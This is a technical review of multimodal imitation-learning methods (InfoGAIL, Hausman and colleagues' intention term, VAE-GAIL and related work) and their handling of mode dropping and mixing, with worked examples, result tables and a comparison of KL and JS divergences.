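| Close, on either side | Wide, on either side | 0 | 1 bit |
| Left and close | Left and wide | 0.216 | 1 bit |

In the middle row, the policy has kept every strategy, but the code selects the distance and not the side. In the bottom row, the policy has lost all the right passes and still earns the full reward for mutual information. Only the discriminator can push the policy to restore them.

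InfoGAIL's objective guarantees only a policy with separate behaviours. Whether those behaviours are the experts' strategies depends on how the discriminator, the starting policy and the data happen to interact. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that the result is a policy that "discovers and separates different strategies" in the demonstrations, which is a fair description of the method's purpose, though not of a guaranteed result.

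One response is to let the code influence the comparison with the experts. *Situated GAIL* (2019) criticises InfoGAIL for giving the latent variable only to the policy, which leaves the discriminator unable to supply different rewards for different tasks. In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019), Yu, Yu and colleagues, including InfoGAIL co-author Ermon, infer a code from each demonstration and give it to both the policy and the discriminator. They treat matching the experts' behaviour under each code as a separate requirement from mutual information. They keep a mutual-information term because they found that a reward function that receives the code could ignore it, much as a policy can.

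### The rest of the InfoGAIL recipe

In the version of InfoGAIL they tested, Li and colleagues also replaced the discriminator's probability with an unrestricted score, so the adversarial part of the objective became E_π[D(s,a)] − E_E[D(s,a)]. This change comes from *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017). If the score cannot change too steeply from one input to the next, the largest achievable difference between the two averages is proportional to the Wasserstein distance. That distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves.

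The Wasserstein loss could bring back a lost strategy even without a mutual-information term, provided that the codes start to differ. In a simplified choice of steering angle, half the experts choose −1 and half choose +1, while the policy chooses −1 under both codes. GAIL's usual reward is 0 between these values, so it gives the policy no guidance across the gap. The Wasserstein distance starts at 1 and falls steadily as the angle for one code moves from −1 to +1. Without a code, the same loss would be of little use to a policy with a single fixed angle, because the distance is 1 at every angle from −1 to +1, including 0, which steers straight at the obstacle.

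Arjovsky and colleagues reported that their loss greatly reduced mode dropping in image generation, and argued that collapse is impossible if the score network is trained to its optimum. They took five training steps on the score network for each step on the generator, while InfoGAIL's algorithm takes one. Both methods limit the steepness of the score by clipping every weight in the score network to between −0.01 and 0.01. Arjovsky and colleagues called clipping "a clearly terrible way" to do this.

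InfoGAIL also started from a policy trained by behaviour cloning. Cloning gave the policy roughly competent driving, but it cannot have taught the policy which code goes with which strategy, because the demonstrations have no codes. For the driving tests, Li and colleagues added image features from a network trained on photographs, a store of earlier runs to sample from, and a constant reward for every step without a crash. The policy also received the car's velocity, its damage and its last two actions.

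In the reviews published by NIPS, which accepted the paper in 2017, one reviewer complained that it combined so many ideas that it was hard to isolate the main contribution, the latent code. This makes the experiments difficult to interpret, since several parts of the method could help to preserve strategies.

### InfoGAIL's experiments

The simplest test takes place on an empty plane, where an agent moves at constant speed and chooses its direction. The demonstrations contain three kinds of roughly circular path, and the agent has three codes. Li and colleagues gave behaviour cloning, GAIL and InfoGAIL the same network and codes, but only InfoGAIL had the mutual-information term. The cloned agent drifted away from the experts' paths. GAIL's agent moved in circles, but its codes did not correspond to the three kinds of path. InfoGAIL's agent followed a different kind of path for each code.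 Li and colleagues show these results in a plot of the paths, without a numerical score.

The driving tests use pictures of the road from TORCS, a racing simulator. One test, "pass", is the task with left and right passes. In the other, "turn", a human driver takes a bend on the inside or the outside lane. Each test has 80 demonstrations of 100 frames and two codes. Early in training, the two codes produced similar behaviour, and the car often crashed or left its lane. By the end, the car travelled further before crashing, and the paths for the two codes were clearly different "with only a few exceptions", though Li and colleagues do not say how many.

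For the "turn" task, InfoGAIL also reports a test with the blended code [0.5, 0.5], which the policy had never received in training, and takes the resulting path as a sign that the method can generalise to some extent. It doesn't report this test for "pass", where a path halfway between the two strategies would hit the other car.

To measure how well the codes corresponded to the driver's strategies, they ran Q on pairs from the demonstrations and checked its output against the side that the driver had really taken. For "pass", they compared it with other classifiers:

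| Method | Trained with labels? | Accuracy on expert pairs in "pass" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 50% |
| K-means clustering | No | 55.4% |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | No | 61.7% |
| InfoGAIL's Q | No | 81.9% |
| Support vector machine (SVM) | Yes | 85.8% |
| Convolutional neural network (CNN) | Yes | 90.8% |

In "turn", Q classified almost every pair correctly.

This is the strongest evidence in the paper because Q had not trained on expert data. Q learned to distinguish the policy's behaviour under one code from its behaviour under the other. It could hardly have sorted the driver's pairs so well unless the policy's two behaviours resembled the driver's two strategies. The CNN's errors suggest that some frames contain little information about the side, so 100% may not have been possible. Q's accuracy was nearly four-fifths of the way from chance to the CNN's.

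However, an accuracy of 81.9% on single pairs amounts to only about 0.32 bits of information out of 1, if mistakes are equally common on both sides. InfoGAIL doesn't report how much the accuracy varied between training runs. The figure also measures how well Q classifies the driver, not what share of the policy's runs passed on each side or how many switched sides partway through.

In the comparison, plain GAIL's car passed on the right and then swung left, so it mixed modes rather than dropping one. Li and colleagues believe this happens because the discriminator receives single state-action pairs, and the two-obstacle example supports that explanation. Their explanation of why InfoGAIL fixes the problem is less certain, because they describe the comparison car as trained on the original GAIL objective. That car may therefore have lacked the Wasserstein loss as well as the mutual-information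 term, in which case the plot cannot show which of them made the difference.

Another table in the paper gives the average distance a car drove before crashing: 914 for GAIL, 1,227 for "InfoGAIL (Ours)" and 1,204 for the human driver. Despite the label, the cars in this experiment had no latent code, so the results don't show whether the method preserves strategies. The demonstrations were 20 runs by a driver trying to go as fast as possible, and "InfoGAIL" here means GAIL with the Wasserstein loss, the store of earlier runs and an added reward for speed. Removing the store reduced the distance by 196 units, removing the speed reward reduced it by 103, and going back to the ordinary GAN loss reduced it by 49.

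Two conference reviewers asked what would happen if the programmer chose the wrong number of codes, and another pointed out that the driving tests used no more than two. The published paper has no experiment addressing either point. In 2022, Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues found in *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models* that InfoGAIL performed poorly on a wider range of tasks.

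### The same reward, derived from entropies

Hausman and colleagues began with a different idea. A policy that has several strategies should be unpredictable to someone who doesn't know the code and predictable to someone who does. They therefore asked for high entropy without the code and low entropy with it:

H(π(a|s)) − H(π(a|s,c))

They write i for the code, short for "intention". If a car goes left under one code and right under the other, the entropy of its choice at the obstacle is log 2 when the code is unknown and 0 when it is known, so the difference is as large as it can be. If the car chooses left or right with equal probability regardless of the code, both entropies are log 2 and the difference is 0.

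The next step uses Bayes' rule to write the policy for one code in terms of the policy averaged over codes:

π(a|s,c) = p(c|s,a) · π(a|s) / p(c)

Taking −log of both sides and averaging over codes and pairs gives

H(π(a|s,c)) = −E[log p(c|s,a)] + H(π(a|s)) − H(c)

and therefore

H(π(a|s)) − H(π(a|s,c)) = E[log p(c|s,a)] + H(c)

The right-hand side is L_I with p(c|s,a) in place of Q(c|s,a). H(c) is constant and p(c|s,a) is in practice a neural network, so the policy receives the same extra reward as in InfoGAIL. This reward is the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct code. Hausman and colleagues note the link and also derive the reward by following Chen and colleagues' argument.

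Their use of Bayes' rule puts p(c) in the denominator, where p(c|s), the probability of the code given the state, should be. The two are equal only if the state reveals nothing about the code, which is no longer true once the codes have sent the car to different sides. Suppose the car is already in the left lane and drives straight on. The action adds no information about the code, so the difference between the entropies is 0, but the final reward is at its maximum because the lane reveals the code. So the method, like InfoGAIL, rewards the policy both for being in states that reveal its code and for choosing actions that do.

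The adversarial part differs slightly from GAIL's. Hausman and colleagues use D for the probability that a pair came from the expert, the reverse of Ho and Ermon's convention. In Ho and Ermon's notation, Hausman and colleagues' reward is log(1 − D) instead of −log D. Both rewards are higher for pairs the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Hausman and colleagues also added random noise to the discriminator's inputs, and reduced it as training went on, to keep the discriminator from becoming too accurate too early. They had considered the Wasserstein loss, but found noise helped most.

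### Arms, walkers and humanoids

Hausman and colleagues trained policies with and without the intention term, so their comparison is easier to interpret than InfoGAIL's. They split the demonstrations into unlabelled state-action pairs and shuffled them, keeping no record of the order.

In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints has to touch one of several targets. The code was either discrete, with one value per target, or a continuous number between −1 and 1. With a continuous code, nobody has to specify the number of strategies in advance. Walker-2D is a two-legged robot whose demonstrations mix running forwards, running backwards and jumping. Humanoid is a more complex body, with demonstrations of running forwards, running backwards and balancing.

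| Task | Code | Strategies in the demonstrations | Learned with the intention term | Learned without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 2 targets | Discrete | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Reacher, 2 targets | Continuous | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Reacher, 4 targets | Discrete | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Reacher, 4 targets | Continuous | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Walker-2D | Discrete | 3 | 3 | 1 (jumping) |
| Humanoid | Discrete | 3 | 2, and a weak version of running backwards | 1 (balancing) |

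These are much clearer cases of mode dropping than InfoGAIL's driving tests. Without the term, the walker jumped and the humanoid balanced whatever code they received. With it, the walker performed all three behaviours about as well as the experts. The humanoid ran forwards and balanced almost as well as the experts, but did worse at running backwards, which Hausman and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of controlling so many joints. In Reacher with two targets, the codes began to separate only around the thousandth round of training.

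With four targets and a continuous code, the policy reached only two targets, with or without the term. The continuous code did not require the number of strategies to be specified, but it failed the harder of its two tests. Hausman and colleagues leave finding that number automatically to future work.

The strategies were also easy to tell apart. In the reviews of this paper, which NIPS (2017) also published, one reviewer called the results good but not "impressive" for that reason, and suggested trying to separate different styles of walking forwards. This matters particularly for the mutual-information term, because its network receives one state-action pair at a time. A single pair from a robot running backwards usually reveals the strategy, since the state includes velocity, but two styles of forward walking might differ only in rhythm, which would be much harder to detect. Another reviewer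 asked how the rewards had been calculated for each code, and supposed that someone had matched codes to skills by hand.

The last task involved a robot arm that grasps a block and pushes it to a goal. The policy learned grasping and pushing from separate demonstrations. Changing the code by hand after the arm had grasped the block made the arm push it. A code can select a skill partway through a run, but the method provides no way to decide when to switch. Choosing the code is also a problem in driving. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) notes that a code drawn at random at the start of a run cannot ensure that the car keeps to a particular driver's style.

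### Two routes from one

Another Reacher test had only one target, which the experts reached "in one, consistent manner". Hausman and colleagues still gave the policy two codes, and trained on only a sample of the experts' state-action pairs to make it easier for the codes to separate. The arm reached the target under both codes but took a different route under each.

Hausman and colleagues rightly present this as a way to discover new solutions to a task, but it should worry anyone who wants to recover the demonstrators' strategies, because the intention term created a difference that was not in the data. Thinning out the demonstrations probably contributed, since it left the discriminator with less evidence about the route between the sampled points. The researchers add that the same thing can happen with several targets if there are more codes than targets, which partly answers the question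 InfoGAIL's reviewers had asked about using the wrong number of codes.

The objective can favour an invented route even when the discriminator is perfect. Suppose that every expert takes route A, that another route B differs from it at every step, and that both parts of the objective are averages over pairs. If the policy takes A under both codes, the JS divergence and the mutual information are both 0. If it takes B under one of the codes, twice the JS divergence rises to 0.432, which worsens the objective by that amount. The mutual information rises to 0.693 nats, which improves the objective by λ₁ × 0.693. The objective therefore favours inventing route B whenever λ₁ is above about 0.62. Chen and colleagues recommended a weight of 1 for discrete codes in their work on images.

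Eysenbach and colleagues used no demonstrations. They rewarded a policy for behaving in ways that reveal its code while acting as randomly as possible. With no other reward, a simulated two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. Some of these behaviours would look like competent imitation to someone who didn't know the policy had no demonstrations. Eysenbach and colleagues also note that a slight difference in states is enough to make two behaviours distinguishable, even if the difference means nothing to a person. A plot in which each code has its own colour and path is therefore weak evidence that a method has recovered the experts' strategies, unless someone also compares the paths with the experts'.

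### A warning sign for collapse

Hausman and colleagues suggest watching the loss of the network that predicts the code. They take a high or rising loss as a sign that the network cannot distinguish the codes because the policy behaves the same way under all of them. They recommend either raising the weight of the intention term or adding noise to the discriminator's inputs, which makes the discriminator's reward weaker by comparison.

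For N equally likely codes, a network that has learned nothing has a loss of log N, which is 0.69 for two codes, 1.10 for three and 1.39 for four. A loss between zero and log N can indicate a partial collapse. If a walker with three codes runs forwards under two of them and jumps under the third, the lowest possible loss is 0.46. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* converts such figures into an effective number of skills by raising 2 to the power of the average reward in bits, which gives 1.9 for this walker.

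The test is easy to run and needs no labels, but it detects unused codes, not lost strategies. The car that picks a side at random at a single obstacle has the highest possible loss, even though it has kept both sides. The car that passes close on the left under one code and wide on the left under the other has a loss near 0, even though it never goes right. The arm with one target and two routes would also pass the test. Hausman and colleagues advise raising the weight of the intention term when the loss is high, but this also makes invented differences, like the one between the close and wide passes, more likely.

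## Codes read from whole demonstrations: VAE-GAIL (2017)

InfoGAIL draws its codes at random, and nothing directly ties a code to an expert's strategy. In *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors*, Wang, Merel and colleagues (2017) instead trained an encoder that maps each demonstration to a code. They then trained the policy with a version of GAIL that rewards it for behaving like the demonstration whose code it receives. Later papers call the method VAE-GAIL.

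If the code records which strategy the expert used, a policy that mixes or drops strategies scores worse than one that copies them all. Whether the code records this depends on how the encoder is trained. Wang and colleagues got simulated robots to imitate a wide range of movements. They showed this mainly with videos and a comparison of walking speeds, and did not count how many strategies the policy kept. Vahabpour and colleagues later found that the method performed poorly on other tasks.

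### A code for each demonstration

The first stage is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks that train together. The encoder maps a data item y to a probability distribution over codes, q(z|y). The decoder maps a code drawn from that distribution back to a distribution over data, p(y|z). A fixed prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian, gives the probability of each code before any data come in. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the data:

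E_q[log p(y|z)] − KL(q(z|y) ‖ p(z)) ≤ log p(y)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the information carried by the codes, and the penalty grows as the codes for one item move further from the prior.

The two sides differ by KL(q(z|y) ‖ p(z|y)), where p(z|y) is the true posterior, the probability of each code given the item according to the decoder and the prior. Training the encoder therefore moves it towards the true posterior. Training moves InfoGAIL's Q similarly, but uses the policy's runs instead of the experts'.

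VAE-GAIL encodes each demonstration as a whole. The encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the sequence of states forwards and backwards. Wang and colleagues average its outputs over the demonstration, convert the average into the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian, and draw one code of 20 or 30 numbers from that Gaussian. The encoder takes only states as input, so it can also encode new demonstrations that don't include actions.

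There are two decoders. The action decoder is a policy π(a|s,z). The state decoder predicts the next state from the current state and the code, one component at a time. Because it models how the components vary together, the code doesn't have to carry that information. The loss for one demonstration is

−E_q[Σₜ (log π(aₜ|sₜ,z) + log p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,z))] + KL(q(z|s₁,…,s_T) ‖ p(z))

This stage is behaviour cloning with a code, so errors can still compound once the policy is in control. But it has an advantage over GAIL, because it trains on the experts' passes on the right whether or not the policy would have made any.

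### GAIL with a conditional discriminator

The second stage makes the cloned policy more robust by training it in the simulator. Its main new part is a *conditional discriminator*, which receives the code as well as the state and action. Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017), from the same research group, had earlier given both the policy and the discriminator a label for the behaviour in each recording, in *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*. A single policy trained this way could switch between behaviours during a run, while switching between separately trained policies often failed. VAE-GAIL replaces the label with the encoder's output, so nobody has to label the demonstrations.

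One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of demonstrations and encode each one to get its code.
2. Run the policy once with each code, keeping the code fixed throughout the run.
3. Take a TRPO step on the policy, with a reward of −log(1 − D(s,a|z)) for each pair.
4. Update the discriminator on pairs from each demonstration and from the run that used its code. Wang and colleagues took ten such steps per round.

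Here D is the probability that a pair came from the *expert*, the reverse of Ho and Ermon's convention, so the reward is the same as GAIL's apart from the code. Wang and colleagues also cap the reward. The encoder does not change during this stage.

The policy is a Gaussian whose mean is the sum of two parts:

π(·|s,z) = N(μ_cloned(s,z) + μ_new(s,z), σ_new(s,z))

The first part comes from the cloned policy and stays fixed, while the second is a learned correction. Wang and colleagues considered starting from the cloned weights instead, but warned that exploration noise could make such a policy perform badly at first. Nothing limits the size of the correction, so the policy can still move far from the cloned one. The survey *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) describes a more direct way to combine cloning and GAIL, by adding a penalty to GAIL's objective when the policy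 departs from the cloned one.

### What the conditional discriminator changes

In the example with two obstacles, half the experts pass both on the left and half pass both on the right. Suppose the encoder gives each group its own code. The table compares five policies only at the moments when the car picks a side. The last column is the average over the two codes.

| Policy under the left code / the right code | JS with GAIL's discriminator | JS with a conditional discriminator |
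|---|---|---|
| Left-left / right-right | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip at each obstacle under both codes | 0 | 0.216 |
| Left-right / right-left | 0 | 0.347 |
| Right-right / left-left | 0 | 0.693 |
| Left-left under both codes | 0.216 | 0.347 |

Only the policy that copies the experts gets a perfect score from the conditional discriminator. The discriminator still receives one state-action pair at a time, but the code supplies the history that a single pair lacks. Given the code, the experts' behaviour depends only on the current state, so matching their state-action pairs is enough to match their runs.

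Wang and colleagues write that the variety of reward functions means training "will not cause collapse into one particular mode". That is too strong if it refers to the discriminator alone. Suppose the car receives the code for going right but rarely does so. Let p be its probability of going right, and assume the discriminator is optimal. The table shows the average push on the score that sets p, calculated as before, alongside plain GAIL's push. The last column gives the push from cloning, which is 1 − p.

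| p | Plain GAIL, no code | Conditional discriminator | Cloning with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.275 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.121 | 0.216 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.999 |

When the car is given the code for going right, training with the conditional discriminator continues to change the policy until the car always goes right, whereas plain GAIL would stop at an even split between left and right. But the conditional discriminator is hardly better than plain GAIL at recovering a strategy that has almost disappeared, because the policy still has to try the strategy to earn the reward. Cloning, by contrast, corrects the policy most strongly when the strategy is rarest. Much of the protection against mode dropping therefore probably comes from the first stage, in which cloning teaches the policy to go right before training with the discriminator begins.

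### Lemma 1 and its assumptions

To justify the design, Wang and colleagues set imitation aside and analyse a GAN that generates an item y from a code z. Its objective averages the following over data items y and over codes z that the encoder gives them:

log D(y|z) + E_G[log(1 − D(ŷ|z))]

where ŷ is an item that the generator G produces from the same code. Their Lemma 1 assumes that the encoder equals the true posterior, so that

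p(y)·q(z|y) = p(z)·p(y|z)

In other words, drawing an item and encoding it gives the same pairs as drawing a code from the prior and then an item that goes with it. The objective then splits into a separate GAN game for each code. With the best possible discriminator, each game has the value 2·JS − log 4, as in ordinary GAIL, and the average is

C(G) = 2∫p(z) JS(p(·|z), G(·|z)) dz − log 4

If half the experts pass a single obstacle on the left and half on the right, a generator without a code has to match a distribution with two peaks. A generator that produces only left passes has a JS divergence of 0.216 from the expert distribution. If the code z specifies the side, each p(·|z) has only one peak, which a single Gaussian can represent, and a generator that matches that peak has no other mode to drop.

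One NIPS reviewer of *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* (2017) asked what the lemma was for and found the surrounding text contradictory, since it presents the JS divergence as the cause of collapse but keeps it in the final cost. The two statements are compatible, because minimising the JS divergence risks collapse when the target distribution has several peaks, and conditioning on the code is supposed to leave only one.

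The argument holds under weaker assumptions about the encoder than the lemma makes. For any encoder, the same algebra works if we replace p(z) with the distribution of codes it produces across the demonstrations, and p(y|z) with the distribution of demonstrations that receive each code. An inaccurate encoder matters mainly because its codes may not follow the prior, which is a problem if someone later draws codes from the prior.

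The other assumption, that z "removes most of the ambiguity", is the one that prevents collapse, but an encoder can satisfy the lemma even when this assumption fails. In *posterior collapse*, which *λ-VAE* (2026) calls a well-documented failure of VAEs, the decoder learns to reconstruct the data without using the code. The true posterior then equals the prior for every demonstration, so an encoder that always outputs the prior matches it exactly, but its codes carry no information. Left and right passes are equally common under every code, so the cost is the same as plain GAIL's. A discriminator that receives one pair at a time again gives the coin-flipping car a perfect score.

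The lemma also assumes that the discriminator is optimal for every code. With continuous codes, almost no two demonstrations share a code, so the discriminator has about one demonstration per code and has to generalise from those with similar codes.

### Will the encoder record the strategy?

Encoding the strategy lowers the VAE's loss only if it improves reconstruction by more than it adds to the weighted KL term. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* proves that identifying one of K equally common strategies without error takes at least log K nats of information, which is 0.69 nats for two strategies. It also shows that the information in the code is at most a constant divided by β, the weight on the KL term. In its experiments on simulated navigation, raising β removed the information about the strategy from the code, and the policy's success rate fell towards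 zero.

Wang and colleagues use a weight of 1 and sum the log-probabilities of all the actions in a run. Suppose drivers steer at −1 or +1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the decoder is a single Gaussian. Knowing the side improves the log-probability of one action by 1.42 nats, which more than offsets the 0.69. If the drivers instead steer at −0.1 or +0.1, the gain is only 0.07 nats per action, so the difference has to last about ten steps. The state must also not reveal the difference, because once the car is in the left lane, the decoder can continue the left pass without the code. The state decoder adds some benefit, but the encoder is still most likely to leave out slight differences in style.

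An encoder can fail completely when the balance is worse, as a recent experiment shows. In *The Latent That Never Was*, Kang (2026) studied Action Chunking Transformers (ACT), a widely used method for cloning robot manipulation in which an encoder gives each sequence of 100 actions its own code. Kang created demonstrations in which a coin flip decided whether a robot handed over a cube high or low. The encoder received the recorded actions, which revealed the choice, but the decoder's inputs did not reveal it at first.

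With KL weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 10 (ACT's default), the code hardly improved the reconstruction. Without the KL term, it reduced the error early in the run by 72%, and a classifier could always identify the height from the encoder's mean output. ACT's default is harsh because each nat of information in the code adds 10 to the loss, while the total reconstruction error was only about 0.09 in the models Kang trained on human demonstrations. VAE-GAIL's loss is much more favourable to the code, so Kang's result is a reason to check VAE-GAIL's encoder but is not evidence that it collapses.

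### How it differs from InfoGAIL

| | InfoGAIL | VAE-GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the code during training | Random draw from a chosen prior | Encoder's output for a demonstration |
| Does the discriminator receive the code? | No | Yes |
| What gives the code its meaning | Differences between the policy's runs | Differences between the demonstrations |
| Does the user choose the number of strategies? | Yes | No |
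| Source of the code for a new run | The same prior | A demonstration to encode, or the VAE's prior |

VAE-GAIL has no reward like the one that led Hausman and colleagues' arm to develop a second route to its only target. If every expert takes route A, A is the correct behaviour under every code, and a good discriminator penalises any other route. The typical risk with VAE-GAIL is instead that the code may leave out a difference that is in the data.

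Drawing codes from the demonstrations also preserves the proportions of the strategies. If a tenth of the demonstrations are right passes, about a tenth of the training runs start from the code of a right pass. With InfoGAIL, the user has to know these proportions in advance.

### Arm, walker and humanoid

In the first of three experiments, Wang and colleagues trained 60 policies for a simulated Jaco robot arm, each to reach a different random target. They recorded 30 runs from each of the first 50 policies, which gave 1,500 training demonstrations, and used the other ten policies for test demonstrations. The task was easy enough that the VAE's cloned policy worked without the adversarial stage. Given the code of a test demonstration, it could reach roughly the same place. When the researchers blended the codes of two demonstrations, the arm reached a point between the two targets.

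This ability, which they call one-shot imitation, goes beyond anything Li and colleagues or Hausman and colleagues had shown. But the arm experiment tests how well the code can represent a continuous range of targets. It provides little evidence about whether the code can keep separate strategies distinct, because an arm can sensibly reach for a point between two targets, while a path between a left and a right pass makes no sense.

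The second experiment is the most relevant to mode collapse. The researchers trained 60 policies for a two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane, using target speeds of −1, 0, 1 and 3 metres per second. The rewards put few other constraints on the walker, so the policies also developed odd individual gaits. The researchers ran each policy 20 times, which gave 1,200 demonstrations, each lasting ten simulated seconds.

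The cloned policy imitated some of them but was poor overall. Plain GAIL, with the same architecture and settings, "simply meshes different behaviors together", and its runs were much less varied. In this report's terms, it showed mode mixing and some mode dropping. Wang and colleagues attribute the incoherent runs to the lack of a code and show both problems in a video.

To test VAE-GAIL, Wang and colleagues encoded 660 training demonstrations, 11 from each policy, had the walker imitate each one, and compared its average speed with the demonstration's. The adversarial stage made the speeds match much more closely than cloning alone did. They added further analysis of the speed errors in an appendix to the published version.

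Speed error is a reasonable test for some kinds of mode dropping. A walker that had lost the ability to go backwards would be at least about 1 metre per second too fast on every backward demonstration. But the test can't detect the loss of one of two gaits with the same speed. It can also miss mixing, because a walker that spent half the run at 3 metres per second and half at −1 would average 1 and match a steady demonstration at that speed. The score also doesn't apply to plain GAIL, whose policy has no particular demonstration to match, so there is no number for how much more variety VAE-GAIL kept than plain GAIL. The researchers could have compared the overall spread of speeds instead.

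The codes give some evidence that the encoder worked. In a two-dimensional map of the walker's codes, demonstrations with similar speeds formed clear clusters. Neighbouring codes also tended to represent similar styles of movement, even when the speeds differed.

The third experiment used a humanoid with 62 degrees of freedom. Six controllers, each trained on a different style of movement from human motion capture, produced 250 demonstrations. The styles included walking like a cat, a chicken or a drunk person. Cloning alone copied the movements surprisingly well, but the humanoid often fell. After the adversarial stage it fell much less often, both for the training controllers and for a second set of five. In another test, the researchers gradually changed the code from one demonstration's to another's over 20 steps in the middle of a run. The humanoid often moved smoothly from one behaviour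 to the next, although it had not been trained to do this.

The number of falls measures robustness, not variety, because a humanoid that walked normally under every code might never fall. The researchers again relied on video as evidence of the styles, and they did not report results for plain GAIL on the humanoid. The experiment therefore shows that VAE-GAIL is more robust than behavioral cloning, but not that it keeps more styles than GAIL.

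One reviewer called the comparison with GAIL "purely qualitative" and pointed out that it covered only one task. The same reviewer asked whether a separate GAIL policy for each style would work as well, and whether the VAE was better than an ordinary autoencoder. Another found the evaluation "largely subjective". The experiments also do not separate the effects of the conditional discriminator and the cloned starting policy, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the variety.

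### Finding a code for a new run

After training, VAE-GAIL needs a code before it can act. The code can come from encoding a demonstration, as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Encoding randomly chosen demonstrations would keep the experts' mix of strategies, but a code from one situation may not suit another. The code may also record chance events that won't happen again, such as another car braking.

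The other option is to draw a code from the prior. During the adversarial stage, the policy trains only with codes from demonstrations, so a code drawn from the prior may be unlike any it has seen. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* uses a standard identity to split the average KL penalty into the information the code carries about the expert's action and the mismatch between the prior and the overall distribution of codes. A heavier penalty makes it safer to draw from the prior, but it also penalizes information about the strategy more.

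Hsiao, Kuo and Sun (2019), in *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors*, avoided much of this problem by using a categorical code. Their encoder assigns each demonstration to one of a small number of categories, so a user can try every code. The method uses only cloning, with no discriminator and no practice in the simulator. In its main test, a robot arm had to reach four targets, one in each quarter of a table. The training data contained 600 demonstrations for each target, and the test used 400 new arrangements of the targets.

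| Method | Code at test time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning without labels | None | 33.25% |
| VAE with a Gaussian code | Drawn from the prior | 49.5% |
| VAE with a Gaussian code | Encoded from a successful demonstration | 77.25% |
| VAE with a categorical code | Chosen category | 98% |
| Cloning with labels | True label | 100% |

Unlike most of the tests by Wang and colleagues, this one shows which strategies each policy kept. The policy cloned without labels nearly dropped three of the four, with 98 of its 133 successes at one target and 18, 11 and 6 at the others. With codes from the Gaussian prior, the successes were spread over all four targets, so the policy had kept every strategy but often missed. When the code came from an encoded demonstration, the arm always reached the right target if it reached any. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that it missed in the remaining cases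 because the encoder had never been given those arrangements. With the categorical code, each category led to a different target.

Vahabpour and colleagues later argued that VAEs are mainly suited to continuous codes. Categorical codes do need a workaround, because training can't pass gradients through a discrete choice. Hsiao and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the choice, which also worked on their other tasks. Eight categories came to match eight walking speeds. In the TORCS racing simulator, the categories separated left from right driving and three speeds from one another, using only features of the camera image. Hsiao and colleagues showed these results in plots and didn't report a success rate.

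Hsiao and colleagues also tested numbers of categories that did not match the number of behaviours, which Li and colleagues had not done for InfoGAIL. With two categories for three driving speeds, the policy grouped similar speeds together. With five or six categories for four targets, it still reached all four, and the extra categories divided up demonstrations of the same behaviour.

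## Does the choice of divergence decide which modes survive? (2019 to 2020)

Wang and colleagues motivated VAE-GAIL by calling plain GAIL "inherently mode-seeking", meaning that it settles on some strategies and ignores the rest. Two years later, Ke and colleagues wrote that the JS divergence GAIL minimises is mode-covering, and that GAIL therefore averages between strategies. The two papers predict opposite failures from the same divergence.

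Each prediction is right in some cases. Minimizing the JS divergence requires a tradeoff between the two failures only when the policy cannot reproduce the experts' mixture of strategies. If the policy can reproduce it, doing so gives a JS divergence of 0, the lowest possible value.

### Forward and reverse KL

Both KL divergences and the JS divergence are f-divergences, which have the form D_f = Σ q · f(u) given earlier. Here p is the expert's probability of a state-action pair, q is the policy's, and u = p/q. The function f must be convex with f(1) = 0, which ensures that the divergence is never negative and is 0 when the distributions are the same.

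| Divergence | f(u) | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, Σ p log(p/q) | u log u | Infinite if the policy never does something the expert does |
| Reverse KL, Σ q log(q/p) | −log u | Infinite if the policy does something the expert never does |
| JS (twice the usual value) | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | 2 log 2, for no overlap |

Forward KL averages over the expert's behaviour, so it mainly penalises the policy for leaving out things the expert does, while reverse KL averages over the policy's behaviour and mainly penalises it for doing things the expert doesn't. According to the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), when the data have two peaks and the model has only one, minimising forward KL averages over the peaks, while minimising reverse KL concentrates on one of them. The JS divergence lies between the two KL divergences. *f-GAN* (2016),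 which extended GAN training to all f-divergences, mentions a weighted version of JS that behaves like one KL divergence at one extreme of the weight and like the other at the opposite extreme.

### A choice between three actions

Ke and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a bandit, a task with one state and one choice. The expert picks action a or b with equal probability and never picks c, which stands for hitting the obstacle. The learner must choose among three policies: A always picks a, B always picks b, and M picks a, b and c with probabilities ε, ε and 1 − 2ε.

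| Policy | Chance of c | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS (usual scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | infinite | 0.693 | 0.216 |
| M, ε = 0.2 | 60% | 0.916 | infinite | 0.274 |
| M, ε = 0.25 | 50% | 0.693 | infinite | 0.216 |
| M, ε = 0.28 | 44% | 0.580 | infinite | 0.184 |
| M, ε = 0.3 | 40% | 0.511 | infinite | 0.164 |
| M, ε = 0.5 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Forward KL always selects M, reverse KL selects A for every ε below 0.5, and JS divergence switches from A to M at ε = 0.25. At that point, half of M's choices are ones the expert never makes, while A omits half of what the expert does. JS is symmetric, so it penalizes the two errors equally.

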